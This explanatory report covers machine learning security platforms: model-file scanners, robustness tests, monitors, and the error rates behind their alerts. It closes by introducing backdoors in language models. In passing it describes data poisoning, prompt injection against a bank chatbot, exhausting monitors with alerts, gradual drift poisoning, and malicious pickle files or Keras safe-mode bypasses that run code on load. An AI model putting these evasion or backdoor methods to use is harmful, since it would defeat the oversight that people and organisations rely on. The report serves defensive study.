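# Secure machine learning lifecycle platforms: how they scan AI systems, measure robustness and report risk, and what they can guarantee

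## What these platforms are and the ideas needed to judge them

A secure machine learning lifecycle platform is software for organisations that build or run machine learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. It combines tools for training, testing and deploying models with security tools: scanners that inspect files, test suites that run deliberate attacks on a model, monitors that track it in use, and reports that summarise the findings as a score or verdict. Many commercial products supply only the security tools and connect to whatever the customer already uses for the rest.

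The machine learning lifecycle covers collecting data and training, testing, deploying and monitoring a model. Every stage produces or uses files, which are called artifacts. Examples include datasets, files of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and container images (software packaged to run the same way on any machine). An attacker can alter these artifacts, and a platform can inspect them.

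The example from here on is an invented bank that runs two systems. The fraud classifier, which the bank trained on its own records, marks each card payment as legitimate or suspicious. The customer assistant is a chatbot that the bank built on an open-weight language model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The bank knows where the classifier's training data came from, but it knows only what the developer has published about the assistant's training data.

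### From DevOps to MLSecOps

Software companies once divided work between developers, who wrote programs and wanted frequent updates, and operations staff, who ran them and wanted stability. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces DevOps to Patrick Debois at a 2008 conference. DevOps merged the two jobs and automated the steps from new code to running program. Releases sped up, but security reviews fell behind. DevSecOps addressed this by adding security checks to the automated process, so that tools examine each change when a programmer submits it and a failed check stops the build.

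MLOps applies the same automation to models. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on such pipelines, dates the idea to a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues. A model's behaviour depends on data as well as code, so the pipeline also has to keep versions of datasets. It has to retrain models repeatedly, because they get worse as the world changes and their training data becomes outdated.

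MLSecOps is the security version of MLOps. Ian Swanson, who ran the security start-up Protect AI, defined it in Snyk's *The Five Pillars of MLSecOps with Ian Swanson* as the integration of security practices into the development and deployment of machine learning. Neelou (2022), co-founder of another start-up, Adversa AI, writes on his conference slides that he coined the word in 2017. Robust Intelligence's *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023) repeats the claim, but its author had run a hacking competition with Neelou and calls him a colleague, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Academics also use the name SecMLOps for much the same thing. Zhang and colleagues describe eight job roles for it, from the business manager who sets the security strategy to a dedicated engineer who tests the models and responds to incidents.

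Spelling out who does what is useful in practice because the people who build models are often data scientists. On average, they know much less about security than ordinary software developers do, according to *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that supports free security tools. Much of a platform's appeal is that it runs the checks whether or not the data scientist thought of them.

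### One model from data to monitoring

OpenSSF divides the lifecycle into nine stages, several of which are kinds of automation. The first is planning, when a team should write a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. For the bank's classifier, the obvious attacker is a fraudster who wants payments to go through and can make as many small test payments as stolen cards allow. After planning, five stages are enough to show where problems arise.

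**Data.** The bank gathers a year of card payments and labels each one honest or fraudulent. The artifacts are the raw records, the labels, the cleaned dataset and the configuration files that set how much data comes from each source. An attacker can poison the data by adding or altering examples so that the model learns the wrong patterns. For example, a criminal who gets stolen-card payments into the records with the label "honest" trains the classifier to accept them. OpenSSF also describes an attack in which an insider edits only the configuration file, so that a model meant to learn equally from two sources gets 70% of its data from the less trustworthy one. Checks on individual records miss this change because every record is still genuine.

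Here, a platform mostly adds an inventory. Protect AI's *The Platform for AI and ML Security*, a sales brochure, advertises a component, Radar, that lists datasets, models, pipelines and applications in an "AI bill of materials". Cisco sells a tool that searches a customer's cloud accounts for models and AI agents, including ones that nobody registered. If the bank learns that a data source was bad, an inventory can help it find every model trained on that source, but it does not detect the poisoning itself.

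At the **training** stage, the artifacts are the training code, the software libraries it calls, and the resulting weights file, which goes into a model registry, the platform's store of model versions and their records. For the assistant, the bank skips most of this stage and downloads the weights. An attacker with access to a public download site may plant code that runs when someone opens the model file, or alter the weights to add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Fine-tuning (further training on the bank's own examples) may leave the backdoor in place. To find malicious code, the platform uses a model scanner, which inspects the file or runs it in isolation.

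**Testing.** The documentation of Robust Intelligence, one of the earlier platforms, describes how a test suite works on a classifier. The customer registers a reference set of clean training data and an evaluation set of data that the model has not seen and that resembles what it will receive in use. The customer also supplies a short program with a function that takes an input and returns the model's prediction. The platform makes many small changes to the inputs, runs them through that function and records where the predictions go wrong, without examining the model's internals. It then reports the results in a model card, a standard summary document. For language models, the suite consists of hostile prompts instead, and Cisco advertises more than 200 attack techniques and threat subcategories.

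A release gate is a rule that stops a model from going live unless its test results meet set thresholds. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes gates that combine automatic evaluation with human review. Attackers can also target this stage by poisoning the test set, so that a bad model passes and the platform records it as having passed.

**Deployment.** The bank packs each model into a container image and puts it behind an interface that the payment system or the website can call. Outsiders can then reach the model and attack it without access to the bank's files. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the term "evasion" for any input designed to make a model fail. A fraudster can try to evade the classifier by adjusting a payment's amount, time and merchant until it looks ordinary. The assistant is exposed to prompt injection, which is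 text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction, such as a line hidden in a document the customer uploads. NCSC also lists privacy attacks, including model extraction, where the attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses the answers to build a copy.

Robust Intelligence's 2023 post describes two cases of people making money this way. In 2018, two people in China got past live facial recognition to enter a municipal tax system and collect $77 million through fraudulent invoices. A New Jersey man fooled the face-matching software of the identity service ID.me and used the accounts to claim $900,000 in unemployment benefits. The platform offers guardrails against inputs like these. Guardrails are filters that check a model's inputs or outputs while it is in use and can block them.

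**Monitoring.** The last artifacts are logs, alerts and the fresh data that will go into the next round of training. A monitor looks for drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Robust Intelligence reruns its tests hourly, daily or weekly, and a dashboard shows the state of every model. OpenSSF describes two attacks on this stage. In the first, an attacker sends harmless but statistically odd inputs until staff tire of the alerts and stop reading them. In the second, the attacker gradually shifts the model's behaviour by feeding in slightly unrepresentative data over many retraining cycles, with each batch small enough to avoid setting off an alarm.

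Each of these components is itself software with access to everything the bank cares about, which makes the platform a target as well.

### Who sells them, and what a team can assemble for free

Larger security companies have bought three of the better-known specialists since 2024. Cisco, the network equipment maker, completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence on 24 September 2024, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). The start-up's work became the basis of Cisco AI Defense. Palo Alto Networks announced its purchase of Protect AI in *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025). Version 2.0 of its Prisma AIRS platform, launched in October 2025, completed the integration of Protect AI, according to Palo Alto Networks (2025). F5, which sells software for running and protecting applications, bought CalypsoAI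 for $180 million in cash, more than four times what the start-up had raised from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). When the deal closed, F5 (2025) introduced two products, AI Guardrails and AI Red Team, and in June 2026 it launched a full platform around them.

The products have become more alike, and all three companies now advertise attack testing before release and guardrails after it. But a customer may not get every part. Cisco sells AI Defense in three packages, and only one includes the scanner for model files, so an organization that has bought the platform may still not have scanned its model files.

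The performance results these companies publish are marketing. F5 (2026) claims "up to 98.2% security efficacy in independent testing" for its guardrails, but its announcement does not name the tester, define efficacy or give the number of harmless messages the guardrails blocked by mistake. The last omission is the most serious because a filter can stop every attack by blocking every message.

A team can also put together most of the parts from open-source tools, dozens of which OpenSSF lists by stage. Great Expectations checks datasets for malformed entries, ModelScan inspects model files, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attacks classifiers, Garak attacks language models, Evidently watches for drift, and Sigstore cryptographically signs models so that later users can tell whether anyone has changed the file. The commercial vendor Protect AI published ModelScan, as well as a free guardrail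 called LLM Guard. With open tools, the bank's engineers can read what a check looks for, which they cannot do with what Cisco describes as "proprietary scanning techniques". However, they have to connect the tools and maintain those connections themselves. OpenSSF also acknowledges that the general-purpose security tools in its list, which came from ordinary web software, fall short on model weights, the origin of training data and resistance to manipulated inputs.

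### Software flaws and learned weaknesses

The weakness in the analogy between MLSecOps and DevSecOps is its assumption that defects can be fixed. DevSecOps works because a programmer who hears about a defect early can repair it with little work. Some defects in a machine learning system are also software flaws, meaning defects in code or configuration that people can locate and patch. For example, if a library that the bank's training code calls has a known vulnerability, someone can identify the faulty lines, the maintainers can publish a corrected version, and the bank can install it to remove the vulnerability.

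Now suppose a user can get the assistant to reveal another customer's balance by making up an emergency. This is a learned weakness, a harmful behaviour that comes from training and not from a faulty line of code. The behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can identify the ones responsible and correct them by hand. Robust Intelligence wrote in a 2023 post that "ML's bugs can't be patched."

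The bank can still reduce the risk. It can retrain the model with the emergency story among the examples, add a guardrail that looks for such stories, or remove the assistant's access to other customers' accounts. Removing access is the most dependable of these, and it is an ordinary software change. Retraining may lower the failure rate without bringing it to zero and may change behaviour elsewhere, so the bank has to test again. A guardrail leaves the weakness in the model and tries to block the inputs that trigger it. *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* (Alspach, 2026) quotes F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, as saying that after finding vulnerabilities in a customer's models, the company can "remediate those vulnerabilities with our guardrails". He is using "remediate" to mean adding a filter while the flaw remains, although for software the word means removing the flaw.

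The same distinction explains an apparent contradiction between vendors. Cisco stated in a 2025 slide, "There is no vulnerability database for AI," while Protect AI's brochure advertises Sightline, a feed of AI vulnerabilities. Sightline covers software flaws in machine learning libraries, packages and frameworks, and a database can list each of these flaws with the version that fixes it. Nobody has an equivalent list of everything that prompts can make a given model do, and such a list could probably never be completed.

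### A match, an estimate or a proof

Platforms show their findings together on one dashboard, marked with the same green ticks, even though the findings rest on very different kinds of evidence.

A scanner that checks the bank's libraries against a list of known flaws reports a match or no match. A match is strong evidence because an engineer can inspect the named flaw. No match means that the scanner found none of the listed flaws, and the list covers only flaws already described by the day of the scan.

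A test suite runs a model on a sample of its practically endless possible inputs and uses the share that fail to estimate the failure rate on the rest. Nearly everything a platform reports about learned weaknesses is an estimate of this kind. The estimate's usefulness depends on how many inputs the suite tried and whether they resemble those the model will receive in use.

Proofs are rarer and narrower. For some classifiers, a mathematical method can prove that no change to a particular input within a stated limit alters the answer, a property called certified robustness. A cryptographic signature gives a similar guarantee. If it checks out, the file is the one the signer signed, unless the key was stolen or the cryptography was broken. A proof holds for every case within its terms, so it is important to check what those terms cover. A poisoned model can still carry a valid signature, and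 OpenSSF points out that signing protects nobody unless someone verifies the signature and checks that the signer is the right one.

None of the three provides a guarantee for the whole system. NCSC tells designers this and advises them to work out in advance how a model failure would affect the rest of the system.

### Error rates and base rates

Every check that sorts items into harmful and harmless makes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Vendors often quote one or both, but the person reading an alert needs to know how likely it is to be real, which neither rate measures. That likelihood is the precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful.

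Suppose the example bank handles a million card payments a day, and one in a thousand is fraudulent. Its classifier misses 10% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,890, about 8%. Eleven of every twelve customers whose payment the bank holds up did nothing wrong. In general, with base rate *b*, false positive rate *FPR* and false negative rate *FNR*,

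precision = *b*(1 − *FNR*) / [*b*(1 − *FNR*) + (1 − *b*)*FPR*].

In this formula, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate when harmful items are rare. If the bank improves the classifier until it catches every fraud, precision rises only slightly, to 9%. If the bank instead cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% but still misses as many frauds as before, precision rises to 47%.

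The same arithmetic applies to security tools, usually with lower base rates. Suppose a model scanner catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On a test collection in which half the files are malicious, its precision is 99%. If the bank uses the same scanner on downloads of which one in 10,000 is malicious, precision falls to about 1%. An engineer who has dismissed 99 false alarms in a row is likely to dismiss the next alert too, even if it is real.

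The formula also uses fixed error rates, but an opponent can change them. A fraudster who works out which payments get through will send more of those. The false negative rate for his payments may then approach 100%, while the bank's dashboard still shows 10% because that figure was measured on last year's frauds.

### What a clean test run allows

The bank runs 300 hostile prompts against its assistant, which handles all of them properly. How high could the true failure rate still be?

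If the assistant fails with probability *p* on each prompt, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%. An assistant that fails on 1% of hostile prompts would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty.

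A failure rate of one per cent would still matter for a public service. If the assistant receives 2,000 hostile messages a day, it could fail about 20 times a day at that rate. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the bank would need 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise the bound above that level.

The rule gives a valid bound only if the trials are independent draws from the attacks the model will later meet. F5 advertises more than 140,000 attack patterns, and if a model withstood all of them, the rule would give a bound of about one failure in 47,000. But the patterns in a database are attacks that someone has already thought of, and many are variations on each other. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single trial than to three hundred. The people who attack the assistant next month can also read about the old attacks and try something else.

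## Scanning software and model files for known flaws and malicious code

The easiest check for a platform to run looks for known flaws in the ordinary software that both of the bank's models depend on, such as the Python libraries that load the weights and the server that passes customers' messages to the assistant. A reported flaw in such software normally gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw a number and a short description. A scanner inventories the bank's software, with version numbers, and looks up every item in the list.

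### Matching versions against the public list

An entry lists a product and a range of affected versions, and the scanner raises an alert if the installed version is in that range. The scanner does not test whether the flaw is present or whether the bank's code calls the faulty function, so the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the range.

The range of affected versions listed for a flaw can be wrong. CVE-2025-1550 is a flaw in Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, that lets a malicious model file run code on the computer that opens it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the affected versions as 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.8.0 in its database entry *CVE-2025-1550* (2025). Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, report in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that version 3.9 fixed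 it. If they are right, a scanner that relies on the listed range will pass version 3.8.0 even though it is still vulnerable.

Many scanners rely on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for these ranges. Contractors for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add product versions and severity scores to the database's raw CVE entries, but they have fallen far behind. An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found more than 27,000 unprocessed entries at the end of 2025, about double the 2024 backlog (Help Net Security, *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026), even though NIST processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). The inspector general expected more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026, but Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs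 Pass 100,000* (2026) put the count above 100,000 by mid-November.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) to the flaws with the most potential for widespread damage. It still lists the others but has not scheduled the work of adding version data to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, who told a conference in April, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." NIST warns that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". Flaws in a specialised machine learning library with a few thousand users could go unprocessed, and a scanner that relies on the NVD alone may then have no version data to match against.

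### Asking a language model instead

One check in AI-Infra-Guard, a free scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, looks for software versions with known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard*, the tool identifies the AI services running on a network, such as programs that serve language models, and compares their versions with more than 1,600 known CVEs. The developers say that this check's false positive rate depends only on whether the tool has identified the software correctly.

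The scanner also inspects agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that give an AI agent a new ability. Lists of known malicious skills don't include newly written ones, so AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to judge whether a skill's files look malicious. Tencent's researchers tested this on 5,520 human-labelled samples and found false positive rates from 1.20% to 18.67%, depending on the language model. The customer chooses the model, so false positive rates can differ this much between companies running the same version of the scanner.

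Suppose the bank checks 1,000 skills for its assistant, ten of which are malicious, and the judge catches all ten. Staff would also get about 12 false alarms with the best judge and about 185 with the worst, so only about one in twenty of the worst judge's alerts would be real. Help Net Security gives no false negative rates, so it is unclear whether the judges that raise few false alarms also miss more malicious skills.

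Reading an attacker's files also exposes the judging model to prompt injection. Release 4.1.9 of AI-Infra-Guard puts file contents in a separate, marked block and tells the model to treat that block as data. Its developers call this "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". Version matching avoids this problem because comparing two version numbers requires no interpretation.

### Why opening a model file can run code

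The weights the bank downloads for its assistant need a separate check, because a model file can be dangerous even when every library on the computer is up to date.

Some weight files are plain tables of numbers, but many use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving an object to disk. A pickle file is a small program. As *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains, loading the file starts a simple interpreter that runs the file's instructions in order. Some instructions create a number or a list. Others import a function from a Python library by name, or call an imported function with arguments stored in the file. The object left at the end is the model.

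Pickle lets a file call functions because a library may need one of its own to rebuild an array of weights. The library names that function when it saves the array, but the interpreter accepts any name, so an attacker can write a file that calls the function for running operating-system commands. Those commands run with the permissions of whoever opened the file, before the model has processed any input. If a data scientist at the bank opens the file on a laptop that can reach the payment records, the attacker can reach them too.

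Researchers have warned about the danger of pickle files since 2011, and Python's documentation tells users not to load them from untrusted sources. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, to find out whether habits had changed. They checked ten times over about two years, recording the file formats in every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The last count, in March 2025, covered 16,661 repositories, of which 44.9% contained pickle files and 21% offered no other format. The pickle-only repositories accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Download counts overstate the number of people at risk, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, but monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising when the survey ended.

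### Lists of forbidden functions

A denylist scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the names of the functions they import against a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan, the free tool from Protect AI, works this way. The method is quick and safe, but it can miss dangerous functions because Python and its add-on libraries contain an enormous number of functions, and many of them can do harm in ways that the people who wrote the list never considered.

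ModelScan missed nine of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues tested it on. Five used functions missing from its list of unsafe ones. Three fetched more code during loading, which a tool that never runs the file could not detect. The ninth contained code that would not run when the file was loaded normally.

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and displays the most severe result. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues (2025) uploaded working attacks to see how the site would label them. Two of the attacks exploited already public flaws in Skops, a format that Hugging Face promotes as secure. None of the site's scanners supported Skops. One returned "No issue", another returned "not a model", and the site labelled both files "Safe". The site also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe" because it contained a Lambda layer, which lets a model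 carry custom code.

Wrongly labelling a file "Safe" is the more worrying mistake, because people rely on the label. In a small survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans its files.

### Lists of permitted functions

An allowlist permits only approved functions, rather than blocking known dangerous ones. PyTorch, the main library for developing neural networks, has a weights-only loader that works through a file's pickle instructions but stops with an error if one names a function outside a short allowlist. This loader has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

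In Kellas and colleagues' test, the weights-only loader blocked all 84 malicious files, but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. That sample drew heavily on specialised libraries, which often need their own functions. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% contained a model that the loader could not open.

How people respond to such an error matters more than the error itself. One model for flair, a text-analysis library, picks out names in English sentences and has over a million downloads. The model needs functions that PyTorch's list leaves out, so flair's maintainers turned off the weights-only loader in their own loading command. Anyone who follows the documentation loses the protection, probably without noticing. Hugging Face's pickle scanner marks the same file as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to go through the file's operations by hand and then read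 flair's source code to establish that the file is harmless, and very few users will do that.

### Deriving the list from the library

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist of functions for each library. A harmless file should need only the functions that rebuild the kind of object the library defines. PickleBall works from the library's public source code because the program that trained the model is usually private.

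PickleBall starts from the model's class, the library's definition of the object that the file should contain. If the class has no special instructions for rebuilding itself, PickleBall adds it to a list of things that a file may import and puts the classes of all its parts in a queue. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall adds that function to both the import list and a second list of functions that a file may call. It repeats this process for each class in the queue until the queue is empty. Across the 16 libraries in the test, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 names, while the lists of callable functions had only 61 to 64.

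Python programs can add new parts to an object while they run, so source code does not always reveal everything a saved model will contain. PickleBall therefore replaces any import that is not on its list of allowed imports with an inert placeholder, and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Many models contain leftovers from training, such as optimiser settings, that are not needed for predictions, and these models load without errors.

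PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for the weights-only loader. Of the 51 it failed to load, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, an image recognition library whose files use inconsistent names for the library's own functions. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand so that their analysis software could parse it.

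The score of 84 out of 84 is limited evidence of how well the defence works, because earlier detection tools had already found 82 of those files on Hugging Face and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners that use denylists. None came from an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Such an attacker would try to do damage using only permitted functions, and Kellas and colleagues leave open whether that is possible.

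### Watching what the file does

Denylists, allowlists and PickleBall all check the functions a file names. RE-MOAT instead monitors what happens to the computer when a model is used. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT as a working version of a general design called MOAT. The design relies on models from the same library doing nearly the same things at the same stage of use. While loading, they read the model file and reserve memory, so a model that contacts a remote server while loading from a local disk stands out.

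A program opens files, starts other programs and uses the network by sending the operating system requests named system calls. RE-MOAT first starts the machine learning library on its own, so that the library's start-up activity does not count against the model. It then intercepts every system call during a phase, such as loading the model or making a prediction with it. It uses the details of each call to translate it into an action, so reading the model file and reading the system's password file count as different actions. Any action not on the list for that library and phase triggers an alert.

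These lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries each. To write them, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked each new action by hand, which could take from ten minutes to three hours. They finished the lists before testing any attacks.

RE-MOAT caught all 31 of the attacks that Digregorio and colleagues tried, including 23 that exploited eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, without a rule for any of them. A denylist scanner can't catch a new attack until someone has described it and updated the list. RE-MOAT can catch one without a description, provided that the attack does something unusual to the computer during monitoring. Some malware checks whether it is being monitored and, if so, does nothing unusual. RE-MOAT has no countermeasures against this, although Digregorio and colleagues know of no model files in circulation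 that try it.

### One set of files, two definitions of "malicious"

The researchers also compared RE-MOAT with five other tools on 334 of the pickle files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. The five were ModelScan, PickleBall, the weights-only loader, Fickling (an allowlist tool from the security company Trail of Bits) and ModelTracer, which runs a file and looks for a few operations that malware often uses. The table gives the number of errors and the error rate under two sets of labels. For tools that restrict loading, a false positive is a harmless file that the tool refused to open.

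| Tool | False positives (RE-MOAT's labels) | False negatives (RE-MOAT's labels) | False positives (earlier labels) | False negatives (earlier labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 35 (12.7%) | 5 (8.5%) | 16 (6.3%) | 7 (8.8%) |
| ModelTracer | 1 (0.4%) | 17 (28.8%) | 1 (0.4%) | 38 (47.5%) |
| Weights-only loader | 117 (42.5%) | 0 (0%) | 96 (37.8%) | 0 (0%) |
| PickleBall | 73 (26.5%) | 0 (0%) | 52 (20.5%) | 0 (0%) |
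| Fickling | 117 (42.5%) | 0 (0%) | 96 (37.8%) | 0 (0%) |
| RE-MOAT | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 21 (26.2%) |

On the same files, RE-MOAT misses more than a quarter of the malicious ones under the earlier labels and none under the new labels. The difference comes entirely from 21 files that the earlier labels count as malicious. Eighteen of them do little more than print a message, using a Python function that can run any code. One crashes before its code runs, one prepares malicious code but never runs it, and one tries to run a script that is missing from the collection. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled all 21 as harmless because RE-MOAT's threat model covers only attacks that compromise the computer, and none of these files does.

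Relabelling also made other tools look worse. PickleBall, Fickling and the weights-only loader had correctly stopped all 21 files, but under the new labels each of those results counted as a false positive.

Either definition is defensible. A printed message does no damage, so a tool for detecting damage is right to ignore it. But a model doesn't need to print a message in this way, and whoever added the code has shown that they can make the file run whatever they like. It may be a researcher's demonstration or an attacker's test. The file with the missing script could also do harm if somebody supplied the script. The bank would surely want to reject such files, so the earlier labels suit its purpose better.

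The researchers were fair to publish both sets of results, but the same threat model shaped both the tool and the labels, which made a perfect score more likely. Even without that problem, missing none of 59 malicious files is consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

The zeros in the other rows are also results for known attacks. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that one version of a new attack had a 63% evasion rate across scanners and got past even PyTorch's weights-only loader.

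### Twenty-three files in 77,974

Roughly a fifth of the files in that comparison were malicious. Digregorio and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the far smaller share on a public site. They collected PyTorch and Keras files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories last changed in 2025. They excluded very large files and those that needed extra software, then monitored each of the remaining 77,974 as it loaded. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by manual inspection that all 23 were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands, and others opened a connection that would let an attacker control the computer.

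Suppose that these were the only malicious files in the set, about one in 3,400. A scanner with ModelScan's error rates under RE-MOAT's labels, 12.7% for false positives and 8.5% for false negatives, would then produce

false alarms: 77,951 × 0.127 ≈ 9,900

malicious files found: 23 × 0.915 ≈ 21

About one alert in 470 would be real.

This calculation is rough because the error rates come from another sample, which contained only pickle files, many of them models from specialised libraries. Scanners may well raise fewer false alarms on ordinary uploads, though the 6.3% rate from the earlier labels would still produce about 4,900. Also, nobody checked the 77,951 files that RE-MOAT did not flag. Some could be malicious, particularly any whose code runs only when the model makes a prediction, since the researchers tested only loading. But even if there were ten times as many malicious files,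 false alarms would still far outnumber detections, with about 9,900 false alarms and 210 malicious files found.

Hugging Face's experience is at least consistent with this. By April 2025, Protect AI's scanner had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to figures quoted by Digregorio and colleagues (2025). That is nearly 4%, if each repository holds one model. RE-MOAT's 23 files came from fewer than 0.06% of the repositories in its study. Many of Protect AI's alerts correctly identify risky features, but somebody still has to work out which ones are attacks.

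False positives are a bigger problem when there are more files to scan. If the bank downloads 20 models a year, a false positive rate of 12.7% means two or three false alarms, and an engineer can investigate each one properly. A site that receives thousands of uploads a day would have too many false alarms to investigate this way.

### What no scanner can decide

Better lists and more testing can lower these error rates, but no scanner that works by reading code can get every case right. If a scanner could always determine whether running a program would do harm, it could also determine whether any program P eventually finishes. It would only have to check a second program that runs P inside a sealed simulation, where P cannot affect anything, and then deletes the user's files. The second program does harm if P finishes, and otherwise it never reaches the deletion. Alan Turing proved in 1936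 that no program can determine in every case whether another program finishes, so a perfect scanner cannot exist. The argument applies to pickle files because their instructions can call any Python code.

The proof does not establish how often a scanner will be wrong on the files that people actually upload, and most malware is much easier to recognise than Turing's worst cases. A scanner can still avoid missing any malicious file by rejecting everything it cannot prove harmless, but it will then reject some harmless files too. Allowlists partly follow this approach, which is why their false positive rates are so high. Running the file, as RE-MOAT does, does not remove the limit either, because one run shows only what the program did that time.

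A common argument is that a model file does not need to contain a program, and Hugging Face released a format called safetensors in 2022 on this principle. A safetensors file holds a header listing the name, type and shape of each array of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loader copies the weights into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a scanner has no code to interpret. Software only has to check that the file is well formed, for example that the arrays fit inside it, and it can always determine this. The weights may still contain a backdoor, but loading them does not run an attacker's code.

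Safetensors is the obvious choice for the bank's assistant, and most developers of large open-weight models now offer it. It stores a model's weights but not the code that defines how the layers fit together, which must come from elsewhere, normally an established library. If the bank takes that code from the same stranger who supplied the weights, safetensors adds very little protection. ONNX, another restricted format, can also store the structure, which it describes using a fixed set of operations. However, many models do not convert to ONNX, and the format is poorly suited to further training.

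Pickle files can also accompany model files in safe formats. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an additional pickle file recording the training settings, although the original developers had released all three models as safetensors.

### A safe format that was not safe

Keras shows how a format meant to store data can end up storing instructions. Its .keras files describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format for data, and the loader has a safe mode that is supposed to block embedded code. Neither had a CVE registered against it before 2025. NIST's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* (2025) explains that an attacker could edit the JSON to name Python functions of their choice, and Keras would run them during loading even with safe mode on. The flaw was in the loader, which treated names in the text as functions to call, much as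 pickle does.

Keras 3.9 restricted the names to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own. Digregorio and colleagues (2025) then bypassed this restriction using functions from those modules. They also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when opening files in its older format. Google's security team declined to treat this last problem as a vulnerability, saying it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code," the team wrote. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

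The name "safe mode" itself seems to give users false reassurance. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners two pieces of code that differed only in whether safe mode was on. When it was off, 44 worried that the file might run arbitrary code, but only eight did when it was on. The fixes also reach users slowly, since some Keras versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer releases.

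Even a safetensors file can be unsafe if the software that reads it is flawed. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, that read a model's metadata (descriptive notes stored with the weights) and ran any function it named. The company's scanner rule *PAIT EXDIR 101* lists safetensors among the formats whose metadata can carry such instructions. The flaw is in the libraries, and the weights remain plain numbers. All three developers had fixed their libraries by the end of July 2025. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws by December 2025. NVIDIA and Salesforce issued CVE numbers, so a version scanner can find old copies of their libraries. TechRadar mentions no CVE number for Apple's library, FlexTok, and without one, a scanner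 that only matches CVE entries would miss old copies.

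## Searching models and data for hidden backdoors

A weights file can contain a backdoor even if it is in a safe format and the software that opens it has no known flaws. Suppose the bank's assistant asks for identification before discussing any account, unless the customer's message includes a certain odd phrase. An attacker could create that exception by poisoning the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, so a malware scanner has no code to find.

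### How a backdoor differs from other failures

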